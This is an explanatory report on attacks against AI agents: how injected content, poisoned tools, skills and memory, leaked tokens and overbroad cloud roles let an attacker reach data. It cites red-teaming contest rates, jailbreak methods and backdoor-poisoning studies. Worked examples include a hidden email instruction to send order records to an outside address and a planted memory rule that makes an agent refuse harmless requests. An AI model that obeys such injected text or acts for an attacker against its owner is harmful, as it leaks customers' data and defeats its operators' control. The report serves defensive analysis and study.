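# How an attack on an AI agent spreads through its tools, identity and cloud permissions to data, and how it differs from an attack on the model alone

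## What are an agent, a tool, an identity and a cloud permission?

An AI agent is a language model in a program loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function the agent may call, such as reading email, querying a database or running code. Tools make requests under the agent's identity, which is the account or delegated authority that other systems check before they respond. In many companies, that identity also has cloud permissions, which let it use computers, file storage and databases that the company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Much of the company's data is stored there. Whoever controls the agent can therefore use its tools, and the identity behind them, to reach the cloud and the data in it.

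A language model without tools has no identity or cloud permissions to act with. It can suggest steps, but "you become its hands", as Granados (2026) put it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, because the user has to carry them out.

The example is an invented online shop. Its support agent answers customers' emails with three tools: one reads email, one looks up an order in a table of 2 million rows, and one sends email. The program that runs the agent is on a rented machine in the cloud.

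### One cycle of an agent

Definitions of an agent vary. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as able to make decisions and take action "with limited human supervision". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition by the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison's definition is more useful for security because anyone who reads the code can tell whether a program runs tools in a loop, whereas people can disagree about how much supervision counts as limited.

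Suppose a customer writes to the shop to ask where a parcel is.

1. The program around the model gathers text: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each of the three tools, and a notice that a new email has arrived. It joins these into a list of messages and sends the list to the model.
2. The model writes a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text with the name of the read-email tool and the number of the message to fetch. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet.
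3. The program parses the call and runs the function. It connects to the mail server, logs in with a credential that the program holds, and fetches the message.
4. The program adds the text of the email to the list and sends the whole list, now longer, back to the model.
5. The model writes its next call, this time to look up the order. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it, or until the program reaches its limit on steps.

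Answering this one email takes three tool calls (read, look up, send) and four passes through the model, though the customer sees only the reply. The last pass just produces a note that the work is done.

The model requests a tool call, and the program runs it. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and results but never its code, so the password for the order table can stay in the program, outside the text that the model processes. This protects the password but does much less to protect the order table, because the program will log in and carry out any well-formed call unless its developer has written a check that refuses some of them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority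 tricks it into using it.

Tool results come back as text and join the same list that holds the shop's own instructions. In Anthropic's interface, the program even sends them in a message with the user's role. The model therefore receives a stranger's email and the shop's rules as one sequence. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents that people install on their own machines (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

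Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. On an ordinary computer, a user's programs cannot access the disk directly. They must send a request to the kernel, the core of the system, which checks it. In an agent, the model is like a user whom the system should not trust, the program around it is like the kernel, and the tools are like the requests that the kernel accepts. A line in the shop's instructions such as "do not send order data to strangers" is therefore a weak safeguard, since only the model applies it and later text can override it. A refusal in the program's code holds whatever the model writes, provided that code is sound. The four agents did poorly here too, because each enforces its file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so a fault in that code can undo the rules.

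### Tools and the protocol that connects them

For each tool, a developer gives the model a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The schema for the shop's look-up tool allows one input, an order number. The model chooses among the tools based on these descriptions and the conversation so far.

Some schemas restrict a tool's input much more than others. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives examples of a weather tool that takes a city name and a database tool that takes a free-text query. The weather tool can only return weather, but the query tool can do whatever its database login permits. Developers who want to save effort will find the query tool tempting because it replaces dozens of narrow ones.

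Most tools run in the developer's own program, but Anthropic runs a few on its own servers, including web search and code execution. A single request can set off several searches before the developer's program receives any response. The developer usually can't check a call to one of these tools before it runs, and can only read afterwards what ran.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and announced on the Model Context Protocol blog in 2025 that it was donating the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Under MCP, a program called a server offers the tools. The agent's application gets the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. The server may belong to the same company as the agent or to an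 outside supplier. In their Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the current version, released that July, the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits. That number is a poor guide to how many agents are live, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported in 2026 that it found MCP servers in 80% of cloud environments and self-hosted agent software in 57% of organisations. Wiz sells protection for such systems, so its figures should be treated as rough, but like the download count they suggest that MCP and agents are widely used.

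The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It recommends ("should") that a human always be able to deny a call, and requires ("must") that servers enforce access control. The list of tools may change while the agent is in use, so the tools available may differ from those an operator approved. A server may also show each caller only the tools that the caller's authorisation permits, for which it needs some way to identify the caller.

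### Authentication, tokens and scopes

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that requester may do. Google's *Learn about authentication and authorization* compares them to checking into a hotel. The guest shows an ID at the front desk, which authenticates the guest, and receives a key, which authorises entry to the room, the gym and the business centre. Like a hotel key, an access credential can work for anyone who holds it.

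An access token is likewise a credential that lets whoever holds it make requests as a given identity, usually for a limited time. The most common kind is the bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard that defines its use, specifies that anyone who has the token can do everything with it that its rightful holder can, without giving the receiving server further proof.

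In the shop, an employee sets up the email tools once. The program requests access from the company that hosts the support mailbox, the employee reads a consent screen and agrees, and the program receives a token that it sends with every later request. The agent never needs the employee's password. This procedure follows a standard called OAuth, which is also the main way MCP authorises agents, according to Booth and colleagues.

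Each token has a scope, the set of operations it allows. Google offers one Gmail scope for viewing messages and settings, one for sending email on the user's behalf, and one that covers reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting everything. The shop's agent needs only the viewing and sending scopes. This grant is sensible but coarse. The viewing scope gives access to the whole mailbox, including every other customer's messages, and the sending scope doesn't limit who may receive the mail. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that a token that allows reading and sending also contains no rule against combining the two to send confidential data to an outsider. Each request passes because the server checks it separately from the others.

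Time limits help somewhat. Jones and Hardt require that tokens expire and recommend a lifetime of an hour or less, so a leaked token soon becomes useless. But an application that needs access for longer can obtain a refresh token and exchange it for a new access token when the old one expires, so the employee's original consent can stay in force far longer than an hour.

### Service accounts and cloud permissions

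The shop's program does most of its work without an employee involved. It starts by itself at night, loads files and queries the order table, so it needs its own account. An account that belongs to software rather than a person is called a service account. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, the usual method is to attach the account to the machine. Applications on the machine can then authenticate as the account and use everything it can use, with short-lived credentials they obtain automatically. The operator can also create a key for the account, which works from any computer, but Google Cloud advises against such keys wherever a safer method exists.

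Cloud permissions determine what the account can use. The terms here are Google Cloud's; Amazon and Microsoft have close counterparts under other names. Every action in the cloud, from starting a machine to viewing a dataset, requires certain permissions, and the provider checks for them before allowing it. An administrator grants permissions by giving a principal a role on a resource. The principal is the identity of a person or program, the role is a bundle of permissions, and the resource is what the role applies to, such as a database. Administrators can grant permissions only through roles, and the principal gets every permission in the role. Some ready-made roles are so broad that Google Cloud warns customers not to use them in production.

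Resources also sit inside containers. An organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain the machines, databases and files. A role that an administrator grants on a container applies to everything in it, including anything added later.

The shop's agent has permissions that it does not need. It has to read help articles, which the shop keeps in a storage bucket, a named container for files. An administrator granted the service account a read role on the whole project instead of just on that bucket, so the account can read all 30 buckets in the project. One of them holds a deployment key, a credential that the shop's release software uses to log in to 4 databases.

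No policy on those 4 databases mentions the support agent. But a program running as the agent's service account can open the file and copy the key, and the databases treat any program that presents the key as the release software. An agent's reach is everything an attacker can read or change after taking it over. That includes whatever credentials like this key give access to, so the list of permissions on the agent's own account understates its reach.

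Google Cloud has begun to offer identities designed for agents. By default, programs do not share these identities, other accounts cannot act as them, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. These features make credentials harder to steal or share, but they would not help with the 30 buckets, because an administrator can give an agent identity too broad a role just as easily. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply it to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when they deploy it. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the replies to the draft, and the page for its NCCoE project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

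### Where an attacker may enter

The order agent, tool, identity, cloud, data is for analysis, and an attacker may enter at any of the five links. An attack that hides instructions in a customer's email starts at the agent, and one that uses a tampered MCP server starts at the tool. In Muruaga's threat model, the attacker may take over one component completely: a tool server, a sub-agent that performs part of a task, or the orchestrator, which is the agent that assigns the parts. Any of these routes can lead to a hijacked agent, meaning one whose actions serve an attacker.

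An attacker can also bypass the model. Someone who finds the mailbox token in a log file starts at the identity and can read the shop's mail without contacting the agent. Someone with an administrator's stolen password starts in the cloud, and if the shop has left a bucket open to the public, anyone who finds its address can read the data. An attack can also move from the cloud back to the agent. If the agent reads its help articles from a bucket, a person who can write to that bucket can plant instructions there, and the agent will load them with the articles the next time it starts.

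## What does an attacker gain by attacking only the model, and what does an agent add?

Suppose the shop had put a plain chatbot on its website instead of the support agent. The chatbot answers questions from a page of standing instructions and has no tools or credentials. It is open to several model-only attacks, which change or extract what such a model says. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes a single path for attacks on a simple chatbot, from what the user types to what the model writes. Other attackers can get in earlier, while a developer is still training the model.

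### What model-only attacks yield

Jailbreaking gives an attacker text that the developer trained the model to refuse to write. NIST (2025) describes two main reasons why it works. Some jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who never says no. Others put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training rarely covered, such as a cipher or a less common language. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted output, some prompt will trigger it. Training that only makes the output rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack.

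An attacker who extracts text from a model gets what the model has memorised or has in its context. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked each to continue it word for word, and kept asking for more. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text in long, nearly exact passages from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Gemini and Grok models complied at once. The other two needed a jailbreak that varied the wording of the request until one version worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% of the text or less. The attacker has little control over what the model has memorised.

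The same kind of questioning can reveal the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and data. Companies may regard these instructions as trade secrets, but the shop's are of little value to an attacker unless they contain a password.

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can make the model misbehave when a trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise, though the planted text was only 0.00016% of the largest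 model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. In a separate test, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The largest model they pretrained is small by commercial standards, so it's uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a leading model.

Stealing a model means getting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. NIST reports that researchers have worked out the internal width and one layer of commercial models by querying their public interfaces, but that exact reconstruction from queries is impossible. Copying all the weights requires breaking into the computers that store them, which is a conventional intrusion. If the shop rents its model, the provider bears that loss.

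An attacker can also run up the owner's bill without receiving anything of value. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists this goal as "Denial of Cash" and gives prompt loops and excessively long outputs as examples. Providers bill by the token, which is a word fragment. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, 100,000 requests that each force the model to produce 10,000 tokens would cost the shop $10,000.

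### From outputs to an account

A jailbroken shop chatbot might tell a customer that a $500 refund is on its way, but no money moves until an employee pays it. The text can still cost the company money. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for refund terms that its chatbot had got wrong. The airline incurred that loss only after a customer had relied on the text and the tribunal had ruled against the airline.

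When an attacker hijacks an agent, other systems act on what the model writes. If the model writes a call to send an order record to an outside address, the agent's program logs in and the mail server delivers the message, without anyone having to read or believe the model's output.

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an environment and a policy that governs the agent's choices. The agent takes a sequence of actions that change the environment from a state s₀ to a state s′. Under its definition, the owner suffers harm if s′ is worth less to the owner than s₀ and at least one of the actions helped cause the change. A chatbot has no tools and takes no such actions, so the environment stays at s₀ until a person does something with its text.

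An attack on the model alone gives the attacker control only of what the model writes. Compromising an agent also gives the attacker control of an account, and with it any action that the account and its tools permit. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in their value to an attacker. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that can read local files and send email, and an IT support agent that can change system files and install drivers. Someone who hijacks the assistant can email private documents to an outside address, while someone who hijacks the support agent can alter settings, copy data or leave machines unusable.

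Harmful requests are also harder to recognise than harmful text. Zhang and Jiang ran one safety system on two sets of tests. It caught all 176 scenarios in the first set, in which a user asks an agent for help with something plainly criminal. In the second set, injected text turned agents against their owners, for example by sending a payment to the attacker, and the system blocked 4 of 27 attacks (14.8%). A payment request looks the same whether or not the user wanted it, so a filter has to know what the user asked for. The gap arose partly because the system's rules depended on particular tools and didn't carry over to others. A general-purpose language model used as the filter had a much smaller gap, catching 62.7% in the first set and 59.3% in the second.

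### What an agent adds

The first thing an agent adds is authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. In the shop, authority consists of the logins that the mail server and the order table accept. A stranger who steers the agent turns it into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

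An agent's authority lets it cause side effects, which are changes that remain after the conversation ends. Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale from those that only reply, through those that also retrieve information, to those that edit files, run commands or change other systems. Of the shop's three tools, only the email tool is clearly at the far end of that scale, and the shop cannot recall a message once a stranger's mail server has accepted it.

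An agent also gives an attacker access to private data. Ahmed and colleagues could recover only training text that the model had memorised well. The shop's agent can fetch the current version of any of 2 million order records, even if the model has memorised none of them.

Many agents have memory that lasts between sessions, usually notes or files that the program reloads. An attacker who gets an instruction into those files doesn't have to return, because the agent will read it in later sessions, even ones unrelated to the original message. A chatbot without memory drops the attacker's text when the conversation closes. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests this attack on agents built on four models, with planted instructions to leak credentials, misuse tools or promote a particular brand.

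Finally, agents are connected to other systems, so a successful attack on one can reach others. NIST describes a malicious email that instructs a model inside an email program to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. Any recipient's email program that has such a model could then do the same. A jailbroken chatbot can contact only the person already typing to it.

### Three events that share the name "agent compromise"

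In some incidents the attacker steers the model through content it reads, whether a user typed it or a third party hid it in an email. The model then writes tool calls that serve the attacker, while the program, tools and credentials all work as their developers intended.

In other cases, the attacker alters the software or its configuration. Someone who tampers with the code of the shop's look-up tool can make it return the correct order and also send a copy elsewhere. Because the model never receives a tool's code, nothing in its input would show the change. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks on agents into eight classes by how they work, and keeps supply-chain attacks and attacks through skills (add-on packages that extend what an agent can do) separate from prompt injection.

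The attacker may also steal the agent's credentials without attacking the model. A thief who had the shop's mailbox token could keep reading its mail even after the shop switched the agent off, until the token expired or someone revoked it.

A better-behaved model can help only when the attack depends on a choice the model makes, as steering does. Making the model more suspicious of strange instructions would not stop the tampered look-up tool, which leaks orders after a proper call, or the thief with the token, who never uses the model.

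Using a stronger model can help a lot against steering, but the benefit is uneven. In the *Bad Memory* tests, the two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, never leaked credentials in ten trials each, while the weaker GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku sometimes did. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. When the planted instruction was to promote a brand, GPT-5.5 complied in all ten trials, the older GPT-5.2 in four and Opus in none. A model that refuses to leak a password may still recommend a product because the request looks harmless.

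These tests also show that steering and alteration can overlap. Planting text in a memory file alters something the agent stores, but the text works by steering the model, so a good model can still ignore it. A backdoor trained into the model is different because it alters the component that would have to refuse.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, conclude that an agent's architecture, rather than the choice of model, drives its weaknesses. They tested two systems, a restaurant receptionist agent and a team of agents that gave advice on shares, with four models each. Because the systems differed in their jobs as well as their architecture, the results can't show which difference mattered.

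### Grave attacks on models and agents of little value

Technology companies' bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, mostly favour attacks on agents. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and that the programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time, and excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme.

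The companies still regard jailbreaks as potentially harmful despite the exclusions. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google wants harmful content reported through the feedback function in its products, which records the model version and context that its safety teams need for retraining. OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular harms, including content that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a model gave a capable person a missing step towards such a weapon, the damage could exceed that of any hijacked support agent, even though the attack produced only text and a human had to do the rest.

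Stolen weights are also serious, and Google's programme does cover attacks that extract a model's parameters. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor use or cut off access. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and search for prompts that defeat it. NIST notes that some prompts found this way also work on other models, including those that outsiders can reach only through a public interface. An attacker could then use such a prompt to hijack an agent, which has more authority than the model alone.

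Many agents, however, would give an attacker little. Suppose the shop's agent could only look up the delivery status of one order at a time, given the order number and the customer's postcode, and reply in the same chat window. Someone who hijacked it would learn only what they could have learned by asking. But the agent's service account can still read all 30 storage buckets, so an attacker who found a way from the tools to the account would gain far more.

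## How does an attacker take control of an agent?

The simplest way to take control of the shop's support agent is to send it an email, since the agent reads every message that arrives. An attacker can also go through the agent's add-on tools, its memory, the web page where employees manage it, a flaw in the software that runs it, or an employee's computer.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

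Suppose a customer's email asks about a late parcel and also contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to look up recent orders and send them to another address. An employee would see only the question about the parcel, but the read-email tool returns all of the text, and the model may make the tool calls that the hidden instruction asks for. This is indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) helped establish the distinction and describes attacks that compromised real applications built on language models.

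Anything that an outsider can write and an agent will read can carry an injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages. The contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also used advertisements, code comments and configuration files. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check the inbox for urgent mail. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, so they are hard to tell from ordinary work.

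Injections already exist on public web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google scanned an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Web authors had hidden the text by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it nearly transparent, or putting it in comments and metadata that browsers don't display. Some of the injections were pranks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten injections, one of which gave complete steps for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Both counted planted text, which is weak evidence of how many agents obeyed it, and neither searched email, where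 an attacker can choose the victim.

### Why the model follows them

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which has troubled websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a prepared command, so a visitor who types SQL can change what the command does. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted better defaults, and SQL injection is now rare on websites.

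A language model has nothing like those blanks. It predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whether they came from the shop's rules or the customer's email. Developers can put labels around untrusted text and train the model to give it less weight. Both make the attack less likely to work, but neither rules it out, because the labels are themselves text and training only shifts probabilities. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

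Attackers exploit the missing boundary between instructions and data by imitating text that carries authority. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that many attacks in an earlier contest copied the markers that set off a developer's instructions, then placed new instructions inside them. Variants of this method worked on every model in the contest. Other attackers imitated the model's own reasoning, so that it appeared to have already considered and approved the request, or announced that a new session had begun under different rules. A parameterised query would have stored all of this as customer text.

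### Poisoned tools, skills and memory

A tool's description can influence the model even when the agent never uses that tool, because the model's context includes the descriptions of all the tools. Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool that an outside supplier offers over MCP. The supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier's server, could add a line to the description telling the model to include the customer's full order history in every tracking request. The employee who approved the tool may have seen only its name and a short summary. The supplier could also add the line after approval.

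A skill can contain instructions for the model, code for the computer, or both. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a skill in OpenClaw that silently replaced a legitimate one. When the user then made a harmless request, the agent used the planted skill and returned output the attacker had chosen. The paper also cites an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed skills contained security vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities are honest mistakes, so the share of deliberately malicious skills is presumably much lower.

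An injection can also get the agent to write a note to its memory. Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the rule to refuse harmless requests. In the shop, an email might ask the agent to remember that a certain outside address belongs to the accounts department. The note would remain after the email was deleted, and an employee who found it months later might not know it came from a stranger.

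### Ways in that bypass the model's judgement

Many agents come with a dashboard, a web page where the owner can read conversations, change the standing instructions and connect new tools. If the owner leaves that page open to the internet without a login, any visitor can do the same. The visitor doesn't need to trick the model, because the agent treats instructions set on that page as its owner's. Other careless settings add to the danger. Deng and colleagues point out that OpenClaw lets users turn off the check on a plug-in's digital signature and the sandbox that confines running code.

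Developers often build agents on a framework, which is ready-made code for calling the model, running its tools and handling files. A framework can have ordinary software flaws, and the agent may pass an attacker's file to the flawed code. Deng and colleagues cite weaknesses in how agents read media files and unpack archives. For instance, an archive can contain a file whose name points to a folder outside the intended one, and code that doesn't check the name will write the file there. Such flaws can expose sensitive files or let an attacker out of the sandbox, even if the model behaves as intended.

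An attacker can also reach an agent through an employee's laptop. Malware on the laptop can type requests into a company agent through a session that the employee has already opened, or reuse the login stored in the browser. The agent handles these as the employee's requests. A second login factor doesn't help much if the employee has already provided it. Using the agent can give the attacker more than using the employee's accounts directly, because the agent may have access that the employee lacks and can search several systems in response to one question.

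An attacker can get in through an open dashboard every time until someone closes it, but injection works only some of the time, so researchers measure how often it succeeds.

### Two public contests

In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, with simulated tools and 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, each a single chat with an agent, and about 62,000 successes (3.4%). Attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (1,613 of 110,089 chats, or 1.47%) and most often against Llama 3.3 70B (6.49%). Entrants broke every model many times in every scenario.

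Zou and colleagues report contest success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. The overall rate is far above the 3.4% found by dividing by the number of chats, so they must have used a smaller denominator, perhaps only the attacks that entrants submitted for judging. If both rates were calculated the same way, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones.

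The success rate in the 2026 contest depends heavily on whether it is calculated per chat or per submission. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats between 464 entrants and agents, 67,634 attacks submitted for judging and 8,648 successes. That is 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. They use the lower rate because entrants could try an attack privately several times before submitting it.

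This contest tested only indirect injection and set attackers a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Success rates per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools through text were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were only slightly more robust, and the correlation could have been due to chance. The company that trained the model seemed to matter more.

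These rates are poor estimates of what would happen to the shop. Unlike a stranger writing to the support address, entrants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. Developers of some of the tested models, including Anthropic, whose model came first, helped run the study, though entrants saw the models under random names. The models date from 2025, and most ran with reasoning mode off.

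### Figures from 2026

Anthropic now reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. The success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, it was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

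In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, The Decoder reports. Anthropic built the test itself, so the scenarios aren't a random sample of what such an agent meets. Even if they were, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attacks succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The shop would therefore learn little about an agent that operates a browser from a test of one that writes code.

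Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models current in mid-2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, Google published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Indirect injections also succeeded more often than direct ones in the 2025 contest. The 97.13% figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's figures because a single score doesn't show what happens when the attacker tries again.

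A harder test can also reveal weaknesses that an older one misses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### What repeated attempts add

A low success rate protects the shop less than it seems to, because the attacker can try again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. That rate was measured against an attacker that combined several known techniques.

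Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once 63% of the time. With 300 attempts, which cost almost nothing to send by email, the chance is 95%.

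Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured results for Claude models with the formula's predictions from the rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* in November 2025. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

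| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
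| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every row. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 2% of attempts succeeded in half of the scenarios and none succeeded in the other half, the average success rate would be 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in only 43% of them, compared with 63% if every scenario had the same 1% rate. The 2026 contest showed a similar pattern. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 0.5% of them. If every attempt had had the same chance and entrants had spread them evenly over the 37 scenarios, they would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13.

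Attack attempts can also be too similar to count as separate. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research on two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. The most effective new attack hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the model trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The researchers attributed this partly to the tools reusing one trick in different words, such as telling the agent that its task is already complete. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

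Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula suggests, because their later attempts have a better chance than their first. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 commercial models. Against GPT-5.4, single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time, but attackers who could rephrase and continue the conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. For three Amazon models, it fell. Cisco tested the models on their own, not as part of an agent, and its attackers could read each refusal. Someone who emails the shop's agent may get a reply that helps with the next attempt, or may get no reply.

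A fixed set of test attacks also goes out of date as attackers adapt. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI systems, therefore argues that security tests have to keep changing. The researchers who studied PISmith and RL-Hammer also built a defence, and Help Net Security reports that ready-made injections got past it less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The two tests used different tasks, so the rewriting explains only part of the gap.

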